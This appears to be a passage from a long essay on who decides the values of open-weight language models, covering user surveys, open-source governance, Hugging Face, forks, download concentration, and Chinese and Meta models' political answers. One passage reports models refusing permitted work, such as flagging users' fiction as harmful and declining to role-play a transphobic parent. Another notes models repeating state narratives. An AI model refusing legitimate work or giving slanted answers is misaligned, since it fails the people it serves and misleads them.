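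People can disagree about a single answer as well as about whole models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters gave differing scores in 85.3% of cases, but with about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, many of those differences are trivial. The systematic differences between groups are more informative. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

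PRISM also asked people to imagine they were instructing a model how to behave, and to describe in a few sentences the traits they did and did not want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted all 1,500 replies by the values they mention. The table shows how many people took each view on some of the main values.

| Trait | Wanted | Mixed or unclear | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
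| Helpful, friendly or caring | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Keeps people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Adapts to the person or setting | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Human-like | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Has guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Biased, or tries to influence users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was by far the most common request, with 49% of respondents asking for it and nobody asking for the opposite. But they meant different things by it. Most wanted correct facts, some wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, some wanted expert sources, and others wanted unpopular claims that they believed models were suppressing. A model that reports the scientific consensus on vaccines would please those who wanted expert sources and might infuriate those who wanted unpopular claims. In one of the recorded conversations, a user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines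 as propaganda.

Of the people who mentioned human-likeness, 57% wanted it and 33% did not. One person wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while others found the idea creepy or feared that models would replace human relationships. More people supported guardrails than opposed them, and several took a middle position, wanting warnings they could override.

The counts are approximate. When two people independently sorted a tenth of the replies, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The replies average 40 words, so people wrote what came to mind first, and someone who did not mention privacy may have taken it for granted. PRISM is more varied than most such datasets, but everyone in it was an English-speaking crowdworker with internet access, which probably excludes many people like the health worker's patients.

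Some differences between groups suggest where developers could misjudge users. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, men were about 12 percentage points less likely to ask for a helpful, friendly or caring model. People with graduate or professional degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. The AI practitioners surveyed by Jakesch and colleagues were more educated than the public and less often women, so a team like that might put too little weight on warmth if it relied on its own tastes. This inference combines two separate studies, and the first presents its group differences only as ideas to test.

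Developers who ask users what they want can also get it wrong. The same study checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 in which a model had made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, and in two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates that people who want the truth can't always recognise it. A developer who trains on their choices may therefore move the model away from what they asked for.

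### What people use open models for

How people use models is another clue to what they want. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many open and closed models through one service. According to HackerNoon's summary, creative role-play and storytelling made up about 52% of the tokens that went through open models, and programming was a distant second.

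This figure is a share of tokens, so it does not show that half of the people who use open models use them for role-play. The data cover API traffic, meaning requests that software sends to a model through OpenRouter, and leave out anyone who runs a model on their own computer or uses an app that connects to a model some other way. If the health worker's charity hosts its own model, her questions do not appear in the data. Counting tokens also gives more weight to long conversations, and an evening of storytelling can use far more tokens than a question about a dose. OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it profits when people use more models.

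Creative writing and programming seem to attract similar numbers of people, so the creative writers who use OpenRouter may just use it a lot. When Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants who had used language models what they used them for, 49% chose research overviews, 37% professional work, 31% creative writing and 27% programming. Those answers date from 2023 and cover closed models as well as open ones.

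There is less evidence about which of these uses the makers of open models have in mind. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier findings that machine learning research concentrates on technical values such as accuracy and efficiency, which are easier to measure in programming than in fiction. Few of the pairs in Olmo 3's preference data are longer conversations, the form that role-play usually takes, which is a small hint that role-play was not a priority. But these data were used in only one step of training one model, and ordinary short examples may also teach a model to write good dialogue. To show whether the makers of open models neglect role-play, researchers would need to compare training data and test results across many models.

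If they do, people lose more than entertainment. Some PRISM participants complained that models had flagged fiction the participants had written as harmful. Another wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the model refused to play the parent.

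## Who decides in an open AI project, and why do non-developers have little say?

Someone whose model refuses a rehearsal like that can ask the developers to change it, but the developers decide whether to act. People in open source projects have long held that those who do the work should make such decisions.

### How people earn a say in open source software

In an ordinary open source project, someone who finds a fault or wants a feature can write the code and send it in as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers accept or reject. People who keep sending useful changes gain trust, and some become maintainers themselves.

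*Discovering Ideologies of the Open Source Software Movement* (Yue, Wang and Redmiles, 2025) examines what people in the movement believe, using interviews with 22 practitioners from 14 countries and public talks and interviews by 41 current and former board members of the Open Source Initiative. Widely shared beliefs included meritocracy, meaning that power should depend only on the value of a person's contribution, and autonomy, meaning that contributors choose their own tasks and nobody can order them to work on something else.

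Together these beliefs leave little room for people who only use the software. They may ask for a feature, but asking gives them no standing in the project, and no contributor has to build it. Developers can often build what they need themselves. Linåker and colleagues found that people who contribute to the shared software for training language models add features they developed for their own projects. For instance, the National Library of Norway worked with Hugging Face to convert some of its code to a different programming framework that the library needed. Other programmers benefited too, but nobody had to ask what the library's readers wanted.

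People can contribute much besides code to an open source project, but those who do other kinds of work struggle to be heard. Superbloom's *Governance*, which draws on the experience of people in scientific open source projects, reports that designers rarely take part in discussions about how to run them. This matters for users because designers are often the ones who test software with them. Designers tend to join after the main decisions have been made, and programmers may see their work as less technical and therefore less valuable. One community manager, tired of hearing that all arguments should stay technical, objected that "nothing is only technical".

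A designer at a university lab hoped to set up an "ambassador council" of 10 to 20 people who would meet once or twice a month to pass on feedback from the main user groups. The council was still a plan, and it would have given advice but had no vote.

Superbloom's account comes largely from people who would benefit professionally if design had more influence. The research on the other side is also slanted, because researchers have mostly asked programmers how open source works. Yue and colleagues say that most of their interviewees were technical staff, and that earlier studies may have overlooked non-technical contributors.

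### The case for letting contributors decide

There is a reasonable defence of giving non-developers little say. In October 2025, 24 researchers and practitioners met at Carnegie Mellon University to discuss whom open source communities answer to. Their report, *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* by Sharma, Bock and colleagues (2025), includes the argument that contributors are, in a narrow sense, the only stakeholders, because they do the work. Someone who asks for a feature may not know how long it takes to build, and probably won't be around to repair it in five years. The report also warns companies not to treat communities as service providers, since companies that simply expect features are often disappointed.

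Contributors are also accountable, at least to each other. A project's version history shows who changed each line and when, so others can challenge the person responsible.

Central control can also protect users. A developer at EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that its core team welcomes suggestions but keeps the final say over its two most popular software libraries. Thousands of people rely on one of them, and a careless change could break their systems.

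Sharma and colleagues, however, argue that anyone with good reason to expect something of a project has a stake in it, even if the licence disclaims all responsibility. They give the example of software that comes with a default password, which users can fairly expect to be able to change.

That reply gives users a minimum standard but no share in decisions, and it works best for faults that everybody recognises, such as a password that users can't change. People disagree about whether a model should put warmth before frankness, and the contributors' case is also weaker on questions like that. Developers know better than anyone how much work a change would take, but that knowledge doesn't help them judge whether a mother would want to hear that her child had been given the wrong dose.

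### Why a complaint about a model is harder to act on

Suppose the health worker tells the charity that doses are hard to find among the pleasantries in her app's answers. The charity rewrites its standing instructions to the model, but the problem persists. The charity then asks the start-up for help, and the start-up posts a message on the original model's Hugging Face page.

Because a model has no faulty line of code to correct, changing its habit would require the consortium to collect new examples or ratings, run another round of training, and test that nothing else had got worse. Choksi and colleagues observe that developers rarely update a finished model because they prefer to use their limited computing power on a new and better one. At best, the health worker's complaint becomes a suggestion for the next release.

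The start-up could retrain the model itself, if it has the money and skill. But outsiders can't easily improve the shared original the way they could with software. Choksi and colleagues report that most changes outsiders propose on Hugging Face concern a model's documentation.

This undermines part of the defence of contributors' power. A version history can identify who broke a feature, but nobody can say who made a model prefer warmth when the preference came from thousands of ratings and several borrowed datasets. Many of the people who did the work also have no say. Choksi and colleagues note that people who label data may have no connection with the open model they helped to make. If influence should follow the value of a contribution, workers paid by the hour to compare answers have a claim to some influence, and so perhaps do patients whose forum posts went into the training data.

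### How long people stay interested in a model

In older projects, users at least have a stable group of people to petition. Choksi and colleagues examined whether such groups form around models, using the public records of 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997 of the models, or 8.5%, had received any comments or pull requests. Those models averaged about two participants and 43 days of activity each.

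Many uploads are probably personal experiments or repackaged copies that nobody expected to discuss, which would make 8.5% look worse than it is. The 43 days could also be too low, because the number of new models was rising fast and many were still young when data collection stopped, but Choksi and colleagues point out that bots and lone stragglers raise the average. Their stronger evidence is that even among models whose activity spanned at least 100 days, comments and contributors fell steeply in the first 50 days and then stayed low.

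Larger communities showed a clearer decline. Choksi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, a statistic based on pairs of dates. For each pair, one checks whether the later date was busier or quieter than the earlier one. Leaving ties aside:

tau = (busier pairs − quieter pairs) / all pairs

A score of −1 means every date was quieter than all the dates before it. Communities with more than 100 contributors scored below −0.3, so the later date was quieter in more than 65% of pairs.

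The score measures how consistently activity fell, not how fast. Part of the pattern may also be unavoidable, since a model that attracts hundreds of people at launch has more activity to lose than one that attracts ten. Still, a large following usually helps an ordinary software project last, and it did not do so here.

When discussion of a model dies away, the people involved don't necessarily leave. Choksi and colleagues looked at models tagged for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on Apple chips, and found that comments surged around one new release, died away, and surged again around the next. They call such communities "nomadic" and found similar patterns among models tagged for art, finance and role-play. Software communities sometimes abandon a project, as when most of OpenOffice's contributors left to develop LibreOffice. Choksi and colleagues write that the equivalent for models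 would be a split like that every 50 days.

Constant movement from one model to the next makes it hard to develop rules, trusted maintainers or a memory of old complaints. It could still give users some influence, because developers who want attention for their next model have a reason to find out what disappointed people about the last one. But most commenters seem to want documentation, technical support or access rather than a role in decisions. One thread about rejected requests to download Llama 3 drew 53 responses, and a single Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments about the speech model Whisper.

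Geneformer, the gene-activity model, is one exception. Its maintainer answered the questions about missing code and data, and outsiders contributed substantial technical changes. Its users are mostly biologists who share a research goal, can read the code and have a reason to stay involved.

The study also covers only activity on Hugging Face. EleutherAI's contributors mostly talk on Discord, a chat service, and use Hugging Face to store weights. Other groups gather on Reddit. Some of the communities that seem to vanish after six weeks may be thriving elsewhere. Finding them would require a study of several platforms, and even that would probably leave out the health worker, who is unlikely to use any of these sites.

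### Who has the final say

Comments show little about what happens inside a project. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and identified five ways of organising a project. The last column of the table is inferred from their descriptions.

| Form | Examples | Who has the final say | Who might overrule or restrain the core developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company | Its own management |
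| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute | Its management; funders and partners can apply pressure |
| Several research organisations | OpenGPT-X, whose model is Teuken | The partners, under a joint agreement | The other partners, and the funder through the terms of the grant |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group employed by or close to the non-profit | The non-profit; volunteers can only withdraw their work |
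| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups on many matters, but ultimately the sponsor | The sponsoring company |

Users do not have the final say in any of the five forms. The forms can also overlap. Linåker and colleagues place Aya, a multilingual project with more than 3,000 contributors, under a non-profit sponsor in one part of their study and under a company in another, because the non-profit belonged to the company Cohere.

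Decision-making is simplest in company-led projects, where outsiders can make requests but the company chooses whether to consider them. Meta also keeps some control after release through its licence, which requires anyone who adapts Llama to include "Llama" in the new model's name.

Research institutes depend more on others. AI Singapore is part of a university and needs a contract for most outside contributions, so contributors usually have to agree in advance on what they will provide. OpenGPT-X brought together ten German organisations with separate tasks under a grant. This arrangement gives each partner a recognised role but leaves little room for people who want to join later.

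The volunteer projects involve far more people, but mostly to carry out the work. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 3,500 passive and 100 active members on Discord. Members built tools for collecting data and gave over 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic language, while the founders made the critical decisions about training. BigScience had over 1,000 volunteers, but Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say.

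EleutherAI sometimes lets a volunteer lead an official project that its staff have no time for. This transfers real power, but it follows the old rule that influence belongs to whoever does the work, so it doesn't help a health worker who can't run a machine learning project.

Public funding does not necessarily give non-developers a say in an AI project, even though governments answer to voters. A developer at Fraunhofer IAIS, the German institute that leads OpenGPT-X, noted that taxpayers had paid for 800,000 hours of processor time to train Teuken and said that the public should get something back. The public got the model, but no say in how it was developed. A funder could make public consultation a condition of the grant, but this would depend on officials thinking of it.

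### When outsiders can join in

Outsiders mostly join after release. According to the interviews, this is partly because pre-training needs rare skills and expensive computers, some companies keep their methods secret, and a late change of plan can disrupt the whole experiment. A SpeakLeash developer doubted that Poland had many sufficiently skilled experts outside the team.

Linåker and colleagues also saw relatively little open collaboration during post-training, the stage that largely determines which of a model's leanings users see. Hugging Face let some start-ups try an unfinished version of SmolLM and used their feedback before the final release, but the start-ups were trusted business partners. Developers cooperated more on tests, since no team can write enough of its own.

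Linåker and colleagues borrow two terms from the programmer Eric Raymond to describe how a project changes after release. It starts like a cathedral, built by a small group to its own plan, and later comes to resemble a bazaar, where anyone can set up a stall. Raymond used the terms for different kinds of software project, but a single model project can be both at different times.

### What the developers want

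Still, several of the developers interviewed wanted to serve groups that large companies had neglected. The Thai company SCB 10X set out to make a model useful to all Thai people, and OpenGPT-X covers all 24 official languages of the European Union. A member of Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, recalled that African researchers could not afford datasets of their own languages, so the network made its own.

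Developers also had motives that had less to do with the public, such as recognition, jobs, skilled recruits and a chance to compete with OpenAI. Some wanted to make an open reproduction of a famous closed model. The goal of such a project is to match the existing model, so its developers can succeed without asking what a health worker needs.

A project with good intentions may also leave decisions with the same people. SCB 10X's aim came from its head of AI strategy, whose idea of what is useful to Thai people could be right or wrong. AI Singapore has gone further by creating a team to identify users' needs and collect feedback more systematically. The team consults users, but the institute still decides what to do with their answers.

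The interviews are better evidence of how these projects work than of how fair they are. Linåker and colleagues chose established projects and spoke only to developers, who had some reason to present their communities as welcoming. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which led SmolLM and coordinated BigScience.

### The company that runs the website

Hugging Face also has power over projects it has no part in. A model's page on the site brings together its weights, documentation, licence, access controls, download figures and discussions, so the company can influence which models a small start-up finds and how easily it can get them.

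That owner may soon be Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 3 September 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

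Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and that people could still choose their own software, cloud services and chips without having to use Nvidia's hardware. These promises would prevent the most obvious abuses, but they mainly concern what developers can build and where they can run it. Huang did not say how the site would rank models in searches or decide which to remove, and he did not offer developers or other users a vote on these decisions.

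Ranking matters because Nvidia has its own models to promote. Huang says it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models. After the purchase, Nvidia would run the main site for sharing models while its own models competed with others for attention there.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). Yet Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reports that Hugging Face made the first approach in 2026, because Delangue thought it needed more resources, scale and visibility.

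US Justice Department officials have also asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) dates that report to 28 October. The Reuters report, which NDTV published as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, adds that such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. An antitrust case would be about competition between companies, not whether users have a say.

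The site could belong to a foundation instead of a competitor. Companies sometimes donate software this way, as Meta did with PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation and the commercial reasons behind them. A foundation would keep any one competitor from controlling the site, but it wouldn't automatically give users a vote either.

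Developers who dislike the new owner can leave, because weights are files and other sites, such as GitHub and China's ModelScope, already host them. The start-up could follow a model to its new site with some effort. Or it might stay and pick whichever medical model came up first in a search, in which case the health worker would know only that her app had started to answer differently.

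## Does the freedom to change a model protect people who cannot change it?

A start-up that dislikes a model or objects to Nvidia buying Hugging Face can take the weights and work on them independently. Supporters of open release often treat this freedom as a safeguard, arguing that the values a model's first developers gave it hardly matter if anyone can change the model.

The economist Albert Hirschman provided a vocabulary for this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers of a company can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Most people who use open models have very little voice. The argument from exit is that they don't need it:

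1. Anyone may fine-tune an open model or fork it, which means developing a separate version.
2. Versions will therefore appear for every set of values.
3. Users can pick the version that suits them.
4. So the first developers' values bind nobody.

The health worker doesn't need to program for the argument to hold, just as people who can't bake still get decent bread if their street has several bakeries. But somebody has to make the version she wants, and that version has to reach her phone.

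### What people can change, and what it costs

Most open licences allow people to change a model. Whether they can do so in practice depends on what they want to change.

Tone, format and stated opinions are among the easier things to change in a model. Bhatia and colleagues shifted a model's stance on immigration using only a ready-made set of example answers. Leanings from pre-training are harder to change, as Christian and colleagues found with reward models. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples also can't supply much of the knowledge a model never acquired, such as knowledge of a language with little text online.

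The cost of running or fine-tuning a model depends heavily on its size. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, needs eight Nvidia H100 chips to run even in a compressed form. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost about $200,000, before the cost of servers. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. At 80 gigabytes a chip, that requires 41 chips, which cost just over $1 million.

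Few teams would buy all that hardware for one job. They can rent chips by the hour, or use a cheaper method such as LoRA. DeepSeek has also released a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, that runs on a personal computer.

Solaiman and colleagues also count human labour and time as costs. To get franker answers from the health worker's app, the start-up would need people who speak the local language and know the treatment guidelines. These people would write the example answers, then check that the new version still gets doses right. For a small model, they could easily cost more than the computing.

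### Which versions appear

People have certainly made a lot of versions. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces how such versions descend from one another, using records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Of the 18 direct descendants of IBM's original, five are fine-tunes and 13 are compressed copies, so most were made to run with fewer computing resources, not to behave differently.

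To see how traits change from parent to descendant, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, the tags that record things like licence, language and task. They turned each model's tags into a list of numbers, with rare terms counting for more, and compared two lists A and B with the cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Identical lists score 1, and lists with no terms in common score 0. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random.

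Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, which is surprising because random changes would produce the opposite. If each fine-tune altered a random tenth of its parent's tags, the two would differ from each other in nearly a fifth. The makers of these fine-tunes must therefore tend to make the same changes.

Many of those changes move models towards English. Models that list several languages tend to have descendants that list only English, and over 75% of all models that list any language include it. Chinese comes second with 4.4%. Model documentation also gets shorter and relies more on templates. Licences become more permissive, which often breaks the terms of the original licence, according to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

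None of this measures values directly. Two models with identical tags could completely disagree about abortion, and a fine-tune tagged as English may still answer in Swahili. Some of the resemblance between sibling models probably comes from software that fills in the tags automatically. Still, if makers were producing a version for every kind of user, I would expect the tags to cover more languages. Instead, they concentrate on fewer, which is bad for the health worker if she would rather not use English.

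Part of the explanation may be who makes these models and why. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who adapt image models out of personal interest and share the results. Fifteen were men and three were women. Seven of the 19 made models that draw anime characters or their clothes.

One of the others, a hair designer, had made a model for Afro hair textures. His case fits the argument from exit, since he knew of a particular need and could meet it himself. A physiotherapist had made a model for educational materials. But she was one of six people who listed only private Discord groups as places where they shared their work, so a stranger searching a public site would probably not find her model. Six in 19 may be an unusually high share, because Kang and colleagues recruited many participants through Discord.

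Communities also publish versions of popular models that refuse fewer requests, which some users want and others would consider worse. Again, the people who make these versions decide which complaints to address. Their audience has some influence, since several creators relied on its feedback as well as their own judgement. But people have to find a model before they can comment on it.

### Who picks the version

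Downloads are concentrated in a small share of the available models. In Longpre and colleagues' data, which run from June 2020 to August 2025, 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Those models make up about a third of one percent of the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads.

Longpre and colleagues used two standard measures from economics to follow concentration over time. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of the market shares, so large shares dominate the result. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among everyone in the market:

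Gini = average gap between two developers' shares / (2 × average share)

The average includes each developer's zero gap with itself. Three imaginary markets show how the measures differ:

| Developers' shares of downloads | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Four with 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two with 50% each | 0.50 | 0 |
| One with 70%, three with 10% each | 0.52 | 0.45 |

A market split equally between two developers has a Gini coefficient of zero, which indicates perfect equality, but it offers very little choice. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index does reflect the small number of developers.

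Concentration was high until late 2022, when the top 100 developers had over 90% of downloads. It then fell sharply as the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion led thousands of hobbyists to make their own versions. The share held by developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to more than 50%. This is good evidence for the argument from exit because it shows that cheap ways of adapting a model can draw people away from the big companies. In 2025 concentration began to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of recent downloads.

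Qwen has since grown much larger. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than three billion downloads in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*. Centrum.cz's *3 miliardy stažení za půl roku* gives Hugging Face's figure for 2026 as about 2.05 billion, roughly five times Google's 418 million on the same site. Automated programs can download the same file repeatedly, so none of these numbers is a count of people.

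Download figures are also weak evidence of what non-developers choose, because they mostly reflect choices by developers, deployers and technically confident users. If the charity downloads a model once, that download might serve thousands of health workers who had no part in the decision.

Even people who run models on their own computers often take what a repackager offers. One group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the last year of the study. It supplies versions for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer without writing code. Someone with a good laptop can use it to try several models in an afternoon, which is probably the closest thing to the free choice described in the argument. But they would have trouble finding out how the models' values differ. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no descriptive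 document.

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between releasing a model and giving people access to it. They divide access into resourcing (whether people can afford to run the model), technical usability (whether they have the skill or a suitable interface) and utility (whether what they get serves their purpose). Utility can depend on things like good documentation. The original weights give the health worker almost none of this. She has no server and couldn't set one up, and documentation for engineers would not help her ask about a dose.

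The charity's app solves most of those problems, but the health worker can no longer choose which version of the model she uses and has to rely on the charity to choose well. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide filters on top of a model, and that the deployer can replace the underlying model without notice. People who host a model themselves can keep the same version for as long as they like.

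### Chinese models and political questions

Chinese open-weight models are a good test of the argument because many people object to some of their answers and have the motive and money to change them.

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services from generating content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Realtid's *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* cites a 2024 Axios report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse. About half concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The Chinese government also encourages open release. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for open source and for "security and controllability" in the same speech. If a company publishes the same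 weights at home and abroad, users in other countries may therefore get the answers that the Chinese government requires.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were fairly low in absolute terms. For DeepSeek V3.1, they were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

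NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found a wider gap between languages. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST had added questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

NIST is hardly neutral, and its DeepSeek announcement quotes the US commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates". But academic research has produced similar findings. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) summarises a study in the journal PNAS Nexus that put 145 political questions to Chinese and other models. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more errors. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and other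 models.

Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found more mixed results in newer systems. He tested models for Vals AI, a model evaluation company, with hundreds of questions in several languages. One Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered plainly that China violates human rights. Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, and instead often endorsed official positions. American models also tended to be more favourable to China when he asked in Chinese, so state rules can't be the only cause. His measure reflects a Western standpoint, since it partly defines a pro-China answer as one that describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

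Government evaluators, academics, journalists and companies with a commercial interest documented this. A user who is refused an answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square will know that something is missing, but if the model gives a fluent answer that follows the official line, only someone who already knows the history is likely to notice.

Several companies have had the skill to change how Chinese models handle sensitive questions. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. In October 2026 Interpretic AI released an altered version of a Qwen model. By Interpretic's count, the original censored 98 of 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and the altered version censored four. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*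 found no outside replication of these results by 1 November. Interpretic used an unnamed language model to judge the answers, and the company warns that an answer with real content may still be wrong.

It is less clear how completely such changes work. Ozerov found that some fine-tunes of Qwen leaned less towards China, but that the original leaning could still come through. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, whereas CTGT's model said that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in them. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that models picked up their teacher models' opinions even from ordinary test questions. CTGT earns its money by training models this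 way, and its result concerns one model that it built for research. Realtid's headline about the same experiment translates as "Chinese censorship leaks into American AI", so a deployer who read only the headlines could have drawn either conclusion.

Altered versions do exist, as the argument from exit would lead us to expect, but they did not automatically reach the people who were using the originals. Anyone who opened DeepSeek's app got the version DeepSeek had chosen. Perplexity's version could help people only if they used Perplexity or another product whose developer had adopted it. Perplexity also had to decide what a fair answer looked like, and its users had no more say in that decision than DeepSeek's users had in DeepSeek's.

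Other people may not have known that they were using a Chinese model. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* says that people who inspected the model's configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3. Few of Rakuten's customers would know where to look for those files.

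CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Airbnb and Uber use Qwen. Someone asking about a late meal or a lost booking is unlikely to see its answers about Hong Kong, so the practical harm may be small. A student using a homework app built on the same model has more reason to care. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. Its report argues for an American alternative and has a clear political aim, but if congressional investigators struggle to trace the models, the student has little chance of finding out which one the app uses.

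Deployers can make some changes easily. The Chinese models Ozerov tested generally showed less pro-China leaning when told they were working for a company in the United States. A deployer could write that sentence in a minute if it knew there was a problem and thought it worth solving.

### Llama 4 and political balance

Developers can also change a model's politics without a government rule requiring it. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said leading models had historically leaned left on contested political and social questions. It wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of such questions and to refuse fewer of them.

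Many users, including the PRISM participants who asked for every side of an argument, would welcome Meta's aim. It differs greatly from a legal ban on criticising a ruling party, because it lets users hear views that the developer might dislike.

Even so, Meta's staff decided which questions had two respectable sides and which had a correct answer. Presenting "both sides" also suits American party politics better than a country with eight parties or a dispute between three ethnic groups. Developers who disagreed with Meta's choices could train the model differently, and Liu and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 suggest this could have moved it towards either American party. People who used Llama 4 through Meta's assistant in WhatsApp or Instagram could not retrain it, so they got Meta's idea of balance.

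### Do deployers who ignore users lose them?

A defender of the argument from exit can accept all of this and reply that users don't need to pick a version themselves. Deployers want customers, so they will look for models that customers like. Core developers want deployers to adopt their models, so they will supply models of that kind. On this view, competition and the law shape a model's values more than its developers' opinions do, and a company that puts its own politics ahead of its customers' wishes will lose those customers to a rival.

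This works well for some people. Someone who writes fiction with an open model through a service like OpenRouter knows at once when the model refuses to write a scene, can switch to another in seconds, and pays for every token. A deployer that ignores thousands of such customers will soon lose income.

The health worker, by contrast, uses an app that her employer chose and that she doesn't pay for, so the charity has more reason to worry about its donors than about losing her. She might notice that the answers are long-winded, but she can't compare them with those of a model she has never tried. Her patients don't use the app themselves, so they can't leave it for another.

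Competition also corrects some faults better than others. PRISM participants cared far more about accuracy and fluency than about whether a model reflected their values, so a deployer whose model gives slanted answers may keep users it would lose over wrong ones. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the spread of Chinese models to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. The models' political answers evidently did not deter enough deployers to stop their spread.

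A small group may find no rival model worth switching to. Wightman and colleagues found that groups whose opinions were far from one model's were generally far from the others' too. A new company might build a model for such a group, but only if the group is large or rich enough to pay for it. Regulation can help where the market does not, though in the Chinese case regulation is partly responsible for the answers people object to.

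Hirschman saw another problem with exit. When the parents who care most about quality take their children out of a failing state school, the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Similarly, once the start-up has a version of an open model that suits it, it has little reason to keep asking the consortium to fix the original, and the people still using the original could lose a capable advocate. The consortium could watch which altered versions become popular and copy their changes into its next release, but it would mostly learn what start-ups and charities prefer.

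## What happened when the public was asked which principles a model should follow?

Developers can learn about users by asking people directly, not only through start-ups and charities. For Apertus's first release in September 2025, the universities behind the Swiss model asked people living in Switzerland whether chatbots should follow the principles in its published charter.

### How the Swiss charter came about

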